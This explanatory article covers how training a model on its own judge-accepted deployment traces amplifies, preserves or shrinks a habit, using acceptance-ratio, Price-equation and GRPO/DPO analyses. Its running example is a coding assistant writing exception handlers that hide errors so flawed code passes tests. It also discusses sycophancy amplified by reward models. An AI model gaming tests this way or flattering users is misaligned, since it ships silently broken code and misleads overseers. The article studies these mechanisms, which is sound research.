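# When training on selected deployment traces amplifies a model's habit and when it only preserves it

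## How a model comes to be trained on its own accepted traces

Training on selected deployment traces means improving an AI model with records of its own work. A company records what a released model does for its users, selects the records that look like good work, and trains the next version on them. The records are plentiful, they cover what people really ask for, and nobody has to write them by hand. But even good work contains the model's mannerisms and shortcuts, and the next version may learn those too.

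Such loops already run in products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' reactions into training rewards and ships a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Similarly, the GitHub Copilot team trained a new model partly on suggestions from an older one, after a language model had filtered them for quality (Visual Studio Code, *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model*, 2026). A loop can also form without anyone planning it. The web text used to train GPT-3.5 included text that people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share, as Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025).

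Stripped of product detail, the loop goes like this:

1. Deploy the current model and let it handle requests.
2. Record each episode as a *trace*: the request, the model's outputs and actions, and what followed.
3. Let a *judge* decide which traces are fit for training.
4. Keep the accepted traces and, usually, throw the rest away.
5. Train the model on what is left.
6. Deploy the result and start again.

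The judge is whatever makes the decision in step 3. It can be a user's reaction, a test suite, a reward model (a model that scores answers), another language model or a plain rule. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) runs essentially the same loop with five judges: the benchmark's true score, the user's stated verdict, the model's own reflection on its attempt (with and without the user's words), and a separate frozen model that sees the user's reaction but not the attempt. Only the true score is always right, and a deployed product doesn't have it.

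Each pass through the loop produces a new *generation* of the model, and the starting model is generation 0. A *habit* is any recognisable behaviour that a trace either shows or doesn't, such as opening with an apology. Its *base rate*, written p, is the share of all traces, both accepted and rejected, that show it. *Amplification* is a rise in the habit's rate from one generation to the next, *preservation* is no change, and *decay* is a fall.

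Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, use nearly the same terms, but call the middle case "maintenance". They score a trait from 1 to 100 and count a run as amplification only if the score is at least 15 points above its starting value at some point from the fourth round on. Some strictness is wise because measured rates vary by chance. In a sample of 1,000 traces, a true rate of 10% can come out anywhere between about 8% and 12%, so a reading of 11% in the next generation is weak evidence of amplification.

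### A coding assistant that hides errors

Take a coding assistant with one bad habit. In 10% of its traces it wraps code in a handler that hides errors, like this:

```python
def get_price(item_id):
    try:
        return database.price(item_id)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If a shop's price lookup returns 0 instead of crashing when the database connection drops, the shop gives the item away. *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar function and explains that such code survives because the error handler makes it fail silently, and so makes it more likely to pass integration tests.

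The 10% is a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy, but the habit is real. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, ran a scanner over 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 matched human files. It found 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones, a gap of about 40%. This is rough evidence, because Parris is the sole author and built the scanner, and because findings per file are not a share of traces. The human files also contain many of these failures, which matters for any proposal to fix the habit with human code. OpenAI has evidently seen the habit too, since the recommended prompt in its *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes an instruction against broad try/catch blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks".

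A test suite used as the judge might well let such a trace through. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined code changes that AI agents had written and maintainers had merged. Tests never ran 81% of the new lines inside try-catch blocks in Python, or 86% in Java. (The Java figure rests on only 43 lines, and the Python tests missed most new code in general, including 74% of new method calls.) A handler that no test reaches has no effect on whether the trace passes. It helps the trace pass only when a test reaches it and it turns a crash into a plausible-looking zero.

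Adding a language model as a reviewer doesn't catch every faulty trace that passes the tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 silent failures among 1,030 traces of agents repairing code on security datasets, and tests and review by a language model together were not enough to catch them.

Users may object to unnecessary guards that pass tests. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, which includes surplus backups and repeated checks as well as surplus guards. In their study with 20 developers, such work lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. So we can't safely assume that the judge favors the habit. Developers may reject the code if they read it, but they may never notice the habit if they only run the code.

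### Four places where the rate can change

Between one generation and the next, the habit's rate can change in four places, and the judge is only one of them.

A shift in the mix of requests can change how often a habit appears, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the assistant adds its handler in 30% of traces that involve databases or networks and in 5% of all others. If the first kind makes up 20% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If that share grows to 40%, perhaps because the product attracts a new kind of customer, the rate rises to 15%. Corrêa and colleagues rule this out by giving every generation the same fixed set of tasks, which a live product cannot do. Finding out whether the *model* has changed requires giving both generations the same requests.

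The judge's selection can also change the rate. Traces with the handler make up more than 10% of the accepted set if the judge accepts them more often than other traces, and less than 10% if it accepts them less often.

Training on the accepted traces doesn't reproduce their rates exactly. A short training run leaves the model close to where it started, whatever the data look like. Most products also have a setting called temperature, and a value below 1 makes likely choices even more likely when the model generates an answer. Suppose that including the handler is a single yes-or-no choice and that the model has learned a probability of exactly 10% for it. At temperature 0.7, which Kongsilp's model uses for its daily work, the handler appears in about 4% of traces. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest option, it never appears. A habit with a learned probability above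 one half becomes more common at these temperatures.

Finally, developers rarely train on accepted traces alone. *The Path Matters* (2026), which studies a small controller that steers how another type of language model generates text, mixes new accepted traces with the original pool at a set proportion, explicitly to avoid self-reinforcement. The production loop in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) instead trains on corrected versions of failed traces, along with difficult examples and replayed older data. Each added source has its own rate of the habit, which affects the rate in the training mixture. If the handler appears in 20% of the accepted traces and in 6% of an equally weighted set of human code, it appears in 13% of the mixture.

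### Choices in the training step

Two loops can use the same judge and traces but affect a habit differently because their developers made different choices about training.

Each round of training can start from the original model or from the latest generation. In the imitation experiments of Roe and colleagues, every round starts from the original model, so only the data passes from one generation to the next. A habit that disappears from the data is lost unless the original model already had it. Corrêa and colleagues continue from the latest generation. So does Kongsilp, who keeps the base model frozen and carries over an adapter, a small set of added weights, from night to night. When weights carry over, a habit can survive a round in which no training trace shows it, and small changes in the same direction can add up.

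Training loops also differ in what they do with old data. Roe and colleagues replace it, training each generation only on its immediate predecessor's outputs. Corrêa and colleagues accumulate it, pooling accepted traces from all generations. If every round adds the same amount, the newest traces are only a fifth of the pool by the fifth round, so a sudden change in the habit takes a while to show up. Kongsilp's loop keeps some old data, replaying the 150 most recent training examples each night and dropping older ones.

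Accumulating traces across generations can also add a second selection criterion. When several generations have solved the same task, Corrêa and colleagues keep only the solution with the shortest plan, and break ties in favour of the one with less reasoning text. This rule is sensible for planning puzzles, but it also selects against any habit that makes solutions longer.

The remaining choice is how the model learns from the judge's decisions, and here three methods matter.

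*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate accepted traces and doesn't use rejected ones. For each accepted trace, the trainer adjusts the weights so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's answer becomes more probable, given what came before it.

This looks tamer than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Corrêa and colleagues prove that the two coincide. In REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning method, the update is an average over N traces:

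(1/N) × Σ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to request xᵢ, ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises the log of that probability fastest, and rᵢ is the reward. If the reward is 1 for accepted traces and 0 for rejected ones, the rejected traces drop out of the sum, and the resulting update points in the same direction as imitating the accepted traces. (Traces from older generations of the model need an extra weight for how probable they are under the current model.) So a team that filters traces and trains the model to imitate the accepted ones has implicitly chosen a reward.

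*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs: two answers to the same request, one accepted and one rejected. For an accepted answer a and a rejected answer b, training minimises

−log σ( β × [ log π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) − log π(b|x)/π₀(b|x) ] )

where π₀ is a frozen reference copy of the model and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the accepted answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly the method penalises moving away from the reference. If both answers contain the error-hiding handler, its contribution largely cancels. The pairs that teach the model about handlers are mostly those in which one answer has a handler and the other doesn't.

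The source of the pairs therefore matters a lot. In Kongsilp's loop, the model can get one retry after the judge rejects an attempt, and a successful retry is paired with the failed attempt. Roe and colleagues always treat the newest model's answer as preferred to the original model's, to simulate users who like each update better than the last. They also use the model at the start of each round as the reference. If training continues from the latest weights, the reference moves with the model, so the penalty restrains the change in each round but not the total change across rounds.

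*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is one of the reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to the same request. Suppose the model answers a request eight times and the judge accepts six answers. If each accepted answer scores 1 and each rejected answer scores 0, the scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each accepted answer an adjusted score of +0.58 and each rejected answer −1.73. Training then raises the probability of answers with positive adjusted scores and lowers that of the others, in proportion to those scores. If the judge accepts all eight answers, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

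Suppose the assistant adds handlers mostly on easy requests, which the judge nearly always accepts. Many accepted traces will then contain handlers, and imitating those traces strengthens the habit even though the handlers had nothing to do with the success. A group-relative method compares answers with a handler only to other answers to the same easy request. They score no better, so training doesn't systematically strengthen the habit. However, a product normally shows its user only one answer, so in a group of eight, the other seven need an automatic judge.

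| Loop | Each round starts from | Old data | Method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | latest generation | accumulates, one trace per task | SFT | program that checks the plan |
| Kongsilp | latest adapter on a frozen base | 150 most recent examples | SFT, plus DPO on retry pairs | five alternatives |
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | original model | replaced each round | SFT | none |
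| Roe and colleagues, preference | latest model (original in a variant) | replaced each round | DPO | none; the newest answer always wins |

### Why acceptance alone is not enough

A habit that appears in accepted traces doesn't necessarily grow, even though imitation makes every token of those traces more probable. If the assistant produces 1,000 traces, 100 of them with the error-hiding handler, and the judge accepts half of each kind, the accepted set has 50 traces with the handler and 450 without, so the handler's share is still 10%.

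We can again treat the handler as one yes-or-no choice, with a 10% probability of "yes". Each accepted trace with the handler pushes the model towards "yes" with a strength of 0.9, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 10%. Each accepted trace without it pushes towards "no" with a strength of only 0.1. The total push is 50 × 0.9 = 45 towards "yes" and 450 × 0.1 = 45 towards "no", so on average the habit stays the same, even though the judge approved 50 bad handlers and the model trained on all of them.

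Experiments without a judge also suggest that accepting a trace does not by itself strengthen everything in it. When Roe and colleagues trained models to imitate their predecessors' unfiltered outputs, the traits mostly persisted or faded. The traits grew reliably when the researchers used DPO and continued training from the latest weights, and in that setup the preference pairs favoured the newest model's answers. What, then, must be true of a habit, and of the judge, for the habit to grow?

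## Theory: over-representation among accepted traces in one round

Selection makes a habit more common when the judge accepts a larger share of the traces that show it than of the traces that don't. The *acceptance ratio*, R, is the first share divided by the second. If the judge accepts half of each kind, as in the example with 50 and 450 accepted traces, R is 1 and selection doesn't change how common the habit is.

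Now suppose the judge accepts 60% of the traces with the error-hiding handler and 50% of the others, perhaps because a handler sometimes turns a crash into a passing test. R is then 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. Of 1,000 traces, the judge accepts 60 of the 100 with the handler and 450 of the 900 without it. Handlers therefore appear in 60 of the 510 accepted traces, or 11.8%. If training reproduces that share and the requests stay the same, the habit grows from 10% to 11.8% in one round.

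### The odds rule

Let a₁ be the acceptance rate with the habit and a₀ the rate without it. Accepted traces with the habit make up p × a₁ of all traces, and accepted traces without it make up (1 − p) × a₀. The habit's rate among accepted traces, p', is therefore

p' = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

Dividing the top and bottom by a₀ leaves only the ratio:

p' = pR / (1 + p(R − 1))

The formula is simpler in odds, the share with the habit divided by the share without it. A rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In these terms

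p' / (1 − p') = R × p / (1 − p)

so each round multiplies the habit's odds by R. (This is Bayes' rule, with acceptance as the evidence.) To get from 10% to 50%, the odds must grow ninefold. Since 1.2 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 8.9, that takes about twelve rounds, provided R stays at 1.2 and training copies the accepted rate each time. At Cursor's fastest release pace, one version every five hours, twelve rounds would take two and a half days.

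Here is what one round does to a 10% habit under different judges:

| Accepted with the habit | Accepted without it | R | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| 15% | 5% | 3 | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 8.2% |

A filter that discards 19 out of 20 traces preserves the habit if R is 1, while a lax filter amplifies it if R is above 1. Training on only the top 5% of traces therefore doesn't prevent amplification by itself. The difference between the two acceptance rates also isn't enough to predict how much the habit will grow. A judge with acceptance rates of 60% and 50% has the same ten-point difference as one with rates of 15% and 5%, but the second judge takes the habit to 25% in a single round.

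The judge's strictness does limit how much one round can amplify a habit. If the judge accepts a share A of all traces, then p' = p·a₁/A, and since a₁ can't exceed 1, p' can't exceed p/A. Suppose 10% of all traces have the habit. A judge that accepts 90% of traces can raise that share to at most 11.1% in the training set, while a judge that accepts 10% could raise it to 100%.

### The same result as a covariance

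Give each trace a habit score h, which is 1 if the trace shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and an acceptance score a, which is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is p·a₁ − p·A. Dividing by A gives p·a₁/A − p, which is p' − p. So

change in p = Cov(h, a) / A

For the handler, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.009. Dividing this by 0.51 gives 0.0176, the same 1.8-point rise as before.

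Evolutionary biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) showed that the change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between gene frequency and number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. Price saw that the mathematics doesn't require genes, and also applied it to students' IQ. If IQ affects the chance of completing a course, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish. In a training loop, the traces are the parents, and an accepted trace has one "offspring" in the training set.

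The covariance form also works for habits that come in degrees. Reply length, for instance, has no single acceptance ratio, but dividing its covariance with acceptance by A gives the change in average length. For a yes-or-no habit, the covariance is p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀). The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when very few or nearly all traces show the habit. For example, with R at 1.2, a habit found in one trace per thousand rises only to 1.2 per thousand, a change that an ordinary audit would not notice.

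Price's full equation has a second term, for differences between parents and their own offspring. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the total change is

Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

where z is the trait, w is relative fitness (here a/A), Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over parents. Gardner calls the two parts selection and transmission. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection, Bayesian updating and common training algorithms into the same two-part form.

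For a trained model, transmission includes anything that makes its new traces differ from its training traces, and it can outweigh selection. Suppose the model learns the 11.8% rate exactly, but the product runs at temperature 0.7. If the handler is a single yes-or-no choice, it appears in about 5.3% of new traces. Selection added 1.8 points and transmission subtracted 6.4, so the habit decays even though R is above 1.

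Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and makes no prediction. Some critics object that it only restates the result to be explained. They are partly right, because we still have to measure the acceptance rates. But the equation shows which rates to measure, and it separates the judge's effect from the effects of training.

### When the mix of tasks creates the link

A habit can be over-represented among accepted traces even if it has no effect on acceptance. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The judge accepts 80% of traces on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. The habit appears in 30% of traces on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. Within each type of task, the judge accepts traces with the habit at the same rate as traces without it.

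| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| With the habit | 150 | 50 | 200 (20%) |
| Accepted | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Accepted, with the habit | 120 | 10 | 130 (26%) |

The habit makes up 20% of all traces and 26% of accepted ones, but only because it is more common on easy tasks. R is exactly 1 within both easy and hard tasks. Pooling them gives an acceptance rate of 65% with the habit and 46% without it, for an R of about 1.4. Biologists meet the same problem when individuals live in groups, and Gardner shows how to split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. Here the part within task types is zero. The part between them is 0.03, and dividing it by the overall acceptance rate of 0.5 gives the whole six-point rise.

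The effect of training on the accepted traces depends on whether the model conditions on the task. The habit still appears in 30% of the easy examples and 10% of the hard ones, as it did before selection. A model that conditions on the task learns those two rates, so its overall rate on the same traffic is still 20%. If the model can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, it learns a rate of 26% for both. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, since they can distinguish many kinds of task but also carry habits from one to another.

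Even in the worst case, this increase doesn't compound. Once the model shows the habit in 26% of traces on every task, the habit is no longer more common on easy tasks, and the next round leaves its rate at 26%. Applying the odds rule again with the pooled R of 1.4 would wrongly give 33%.

Accepted traces do come disproportionately from easy tasks. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt each of about 8,300 medical exam questions ten times and kept the correct solutions for training. Most of these came from the simpler questions, and even the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got no correct solution for more than 500 questions. Keeping one accepted trace per task, as Corrêa and colleagues do, reduces the imbalance. With ten attempts per task in the example above, 89% of hard tasks would yield at least one accepted trace, and the habit's rate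 in the training set would be 20.6% instead of 26%. But this requires repeated attempts at the same task, and a product usually makes only one.

Acceptance rates differ less between types of coding work than in the example, but still enough to matter. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI agents. Maintainers merged 82.1% of those for documentation and 66.1% of those for new features. With these rates, the habit in the example rises from 20% to about 21%, and the pooled R is 1.07. That would be easy to mistake for a mild preference in the judge. Pooling also misleads in comparisons between agents. OpenAI's Codex had a much higher overall acceptance rate than Devin, Cognition AI's agent, but a lower one on test-writing tasks.

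The mix of tasks can also hide a real preference. If the habit's rates are swapped, so that it appears in 10% of traces on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and R is 1.2 within each type, the habit appears in 16.2% of accepted traces. That is down from 20%, so the habit seems to be fading. But a model that conditions on the task learns rates of 11.8% for easy tasks and 34% for hard ones, so its overall rate on the original traffic rises to 22.9%.

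GRPO and DPO remove this effect by comparing answers to the same request, so difficulty is the same for every answer. If a product has only one answer per request, its developers can at least calculate R separately for each type of task, following Pinna and colleagues' advice to compare agents within task types. Some confounding will remain because tasks of the same type, such as documentation, aren't all equally easy.

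Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the covariance result for language models within a single prompt and tested it. The habit they studied was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then let a model answer each prompt several times and kept only the answer with the highest score. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the selection term, because the researchers had sorted the prompts using scores on a different model's answers. The experiment doesn't test transmission, because they didn't train the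 model on the selected answers.

### What imitating accepted traces optimises

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what problem a developer is solving by keeping successful traces and imitating them. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Write π₀ for the old policy and π₊ for the one that exactly imitates successful traces. Bayes' rule gives

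π₊(action | state) = π₀(action | state) × Q / V

where Q is the probability of success after taking that action and V is the probability of success before choosing. If we treat the handler as a single choice and acceptance as success, Q is 0.60 with the handler and 0.50 without it, and V is 0.51. The handler's new probability is 0.1 × 0.60/0.51 = 11.8%, so this is the odds rule in different notation.

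Russo proves that this update solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods look for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one, because data from the old policy become a poor guide to policies far away from it. The distance in this case is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (π(action) − π₀(action))² / π₀(action)

Dividing by π₀ gives more weight to probability moved onto actions that were rare before. In most trust-region methods the developer chooses the maximum distance, but here the data determine it through what Russo calls *action-influence*, which is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions, divided by V². Action-influence is large when the choice of action strongly affects success.

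The theorem comes with an identity. In every state, the relative improvement (the average advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by V), the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal. The handler example confirms it:

- **Relative improvement:** the acceptance rate rises from 0.51 to 0.11765 × 0.60 + 0.88235 × 0.50 = 0.51176. The gain of 0.00176, divided by 0.51, is 0.00346.
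- **Policy change:** 0.01765²/0.1 + 0.01765²/0.9 = 0.00346.
- **Action-influence:** 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.50)² / 0.51² = 0.00346.

Raising the handler's rate to 12% would increase acceptance slightly more, but the distance would be 0.0044, which is over the limit. Similarly, in evolutionary theory, selection changes average fitness by an amount equal to the variance in fitness (Frank, *The Price Equation Program*, 2018).

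Russo concludes that success conditioning is cautious, which is true when measured by acceptance. Always using the handler would raise acceptance to 60%, and one round achieves only 2% of that increase. When actions make little difference to success, the policy hardly changes. But the habit grows much faster than acceptance in this example. The handler's rate rises by 1.8 points, while acceptance rises by less than 0.2 points, which a team would struggle to detect. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that if exact rounds continue, then under mild conditions the policy approaches the best one available among actions the starting policy already used.

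Because the identity holds separately in every state, the mix of easy and hard tasks can't distort what an exact learner learns. In that example, the habit doesn't affect success on any task, so its action-influence is zero and the policy doesn't change, even though the habit appears in 26% of accepted traces.

In practice, training is not exact. For text generation, Russo proves that a model's success rate lies within √(Δ/2) of the ideal one, where Δ is the model's excess imitation loss per trace. This bound guarantees some of the handler example's 0.00176 gain only if Δ is below about 0.000006. It is a worst-case bound, so training may do much better.

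### When success means acceptance by a flawed judge

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as success. If success means acceptance by a judge, exact imitation can't lower the acceptance rate, but it can lower the quality of the work.

Suppose that 40% of traces with the handler are really good, compared with 55% of those without it, while the judge still accepts 60% and 50%. After one round, acceptance has risen from 51.0% to 51.2%, and the share of good traces has fallen from 53.5% to 53.2%. Russo has a formula for such cases. In a given state, let Ĩ be the action-influence on acceptance and I the action-influence on true success. Then

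true gain from imitating accepted traces / true gain from imitating good traces = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

The correlation is between the actions' effects on acceptance and their effects on true success. With two actions, it must be +1 or −1 if both effects are nonzero, and here it is −1. The square root is 0.70. Imitating truly good traces would have raised quality by 0.38 points, so imitating the accepted ones lowers it by 0.26.

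A full trace contains many choices, and the judge may be right about most of them. The correlation can then be positive for nearly every choice and negative for the handler, so the model gets better overall while the harmful habit grows. Russo suggests estimating improvement from the size of the policy change, which can be calculated from the two models and the stored traces without new judgments. If the judge is flawed, this estimate covers only improvement in acceptance.

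Russo also warns that a threshold can be too high when developers keep only traces scored above it, as they do with many judges. His example has 100 options with scores between 0 and 1. One option is reliable and averages 0.9. The other 99 are erratic, averaging 0.5 with scores clustered near 0 and near 1. A fairly high threshold picks out the reliable option well, but a very high one favours the erratic options, because they occasionally score almost 1 and the reliable option rarely does. Imitating the accepted traces then lowers the average score.

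The same option can go from strongly favoured to strongly disfavoured as the cut-off rises. In the example, the reliable option clears a cut-off of 0.8 in 92% of attempts, compared with 30% for a typical erratic option, so R is about 3.1. At 0.99, the figures are 1.5% and 6.4%, and R is about 0.24. Shapira and colleagues find a similar danger when developers train hard against a reward model, where a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

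Russo describes accepting each trace with a probability equal to its score instead of using a cut-off, so a trace scoring 0.7 has a 70% chance of acceptance. Imitating these traces does improve the average score, at least when the imitation is exact. But progress is slower, because R for the reliable option is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, compared with 3.1 for a threshold of 0.8.

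## Theory: when the judge's errors favour a harmful habit

If R is above 1, the habit may improve the work, or the judge's errors may favour the habit. To tell these apart, we need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

A trace is *good* if it does what the developer really wants, whether or not the judge accepts it. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good traces it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad traces it accepts. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is *Youden's index*. A perfect judge has a J of 1, one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and one that accepts a larger share of bad traces than good ones has a negative J.

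If a share q of a group of traces is good, the judge accepts

a = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR = FPR + J × q

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct surveys for errors in medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The test missed about 6% of infections and wrongly came back positive for about 3% of uninfected people, so the estimated true rate was 2.4%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If J is 0, the share of positive results depends only on the test, so it can't be used to estimate the true rate.

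If the test works better in one group than in another, the correction needs separate error rates for each group. Even small differences can bias the estimate. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the estimated odds ratio was 9% too high when the test detected 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, and 4% too low when the two rates were swapped.

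### Separating quality from error

Write H for traces with the habit and N for traces without it. Suppose first that the judge made the same errors on both. It would then accept FPR_N + J_N × q_H of the traces with the habit, which differs from a_N by (q_H − q_N) × J_N. Any remaining difference must come from errors that go with the habit. Altogether,

a_H − a_N = (q_H − q_N) × J_N + q_H × (TPR_H − TPR_N) + (1 − q_H) × (FPR_H − FPR_N)

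The first term is the habit's real effect on quality, scaled down because the judge makes errors. The other two terms measure *correlated label error*, which is the judge's extra leniency or harshness towards traces with the habit, with one term for good traces and one for bad.

If the errors are independent of the habit, only the first term remains. Then, if J is positive, useful habits grow, neutral ones stay level and harmful ones decay. If J is negative, useful habits decay and harmful ones grow.

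Under a judge with a positive J, a harmful habit can grow only through correlated errors that outweigh the harm it does. A useful habit can grow without such errors, and so can one that the judge is meant to favour. If a company wants short answers and instructs its judge accordingly, shortness is part of what "good" means. A neutral habit does no harm to outweigh, so even a slight bias in the judge will make it more or less common.

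The developer therefore has to define "good" first. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning. If "good" only means passing the test suite, writing handlers that hide errors is a useful habit when it gets code through the tests.

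### The tipping point

Handlers appear in 10% of the coding assistant's traces. Suppose 40% of those traces are good, compared with 50% of the others. The judge accepts 90% of good traces, with or without a handler, and 10% of bad traces without one. The table shows what happens as the judge accepts more of the bad traces with a handler.

| FPR with the handler | Accepted with the handler | Accepted without it | R | New rate | Judge's accuracy |
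|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 50% | 0.84 | 8.5% | 90.0% |
| 23.3% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% | 89.2% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

In the last row, the handler's real harm contributes −0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08 to the difference in acceptance, and the judge's leniency contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18. The sum is +0.10, so the habit grows.

The judge's accuracy hardly changes, because only 6% of traces are both bad and have a handler. An audit of 1,000 random verdicts has a margin of error of about two points, so it could easily miss the difference between a judge that shrinks the habit and one that spreads it. The overall J is no more helpful, since it falls only from 0.80 to about 0.77.

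If the TPR is the same for both kinds of trace, the tipping point is where

FPR_H − FPR_N = J_N × (q_N − q_H) / (1 − q_H)

In this example, the judge starts to favour the habit when its extra leniency towards bad traces with handlers passes 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 13.3 points. The threshold is lower for a noisier judge. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 30%, J is 0.3 and the threshold is five points. Random errors don't favour the habit, but they weaken the selection against it.

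The more harmful the habit, the more lenient the judge must be for it to grow. If every trace with a handler were bad, the judge would have to accept more than half of them. The judge already accepts 90% of good traces, so accepting all the good ones with handlers would raise the acceptance rate for traces with handlers by only 0.04, half the increase needed for the habit to grow.

### Where correlated errors come from

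Exception handlers that hide errors are a likely source of correlated errors by the judge, since they can turn a crash into a passing test. A habit of writing slow code may be just as harmful, but it doesn't make wrong results pass the tests.

The type of judge also matters. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, a rule that compared final answers on a maths benchmark rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A judge that almost never accepts bad work can't do much to spread a harmful habit, but it can suppress a harmless one. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Such rejections alone could cause a habit of writing 1/2 instead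 of 0.5 to decay.

Human raters also make correlated errors. Shapira and colleagues found that their reward models often scored agreement with a false belief above correction, and they attribute this bias to the people who compare answers. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create it. A reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly scores agreement higher on average if and only if the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

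Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs without the reward model favouring it. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds add up to 9 × 0.41 − 4.60, which is negative, so the reward model favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a user with a false belief may prefer the answer that repeats it. They didn't test this, but feedback in a deployed product normally comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

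They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing agreement. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the equivalent is to discard accepted traces with the habit until R is 1. If the judge accepts 60 traces with handlers and 450 without, discarding 10 of the 60 leaves handlers in 10% of the training set. This method requires a reliable way to detect the habit, and it only keeps the habit at the same rate, whereas a judge with independent errors would have reduced it to 8.5%.

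### When the habit is being wrong

The simplest harmful habit is giving a wrong answer. Every trace with this habit is bad and every trace without it is good, so the difference in acceptance rates is FPR − TPR, or −J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how this habit changes under GRPO, which compares several answers to the same request.

Let p be the share of answers to a request that are wrong. Good answers earn an average reward of TPR and wrong ones earn FPR, so the gap between them is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, which turns the gap into J/σ. This pushes the log-odds of a wrong answer down by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), because a comparison needs answers of both kinds. A shift in log-odds then changes p itself in proportion to p(1 − p). The result is

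dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Rad and colleagues liken this to the *replicator equation* of evolutionary theory, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average. If there are several kinds of right and wrong answer, the speed changes but the direction doesn't. Imitating accepted traces gives the same direction, since the covariance formula puts the change in p at −p(1 − p) × J/A, where A is the overall acceptance rate.

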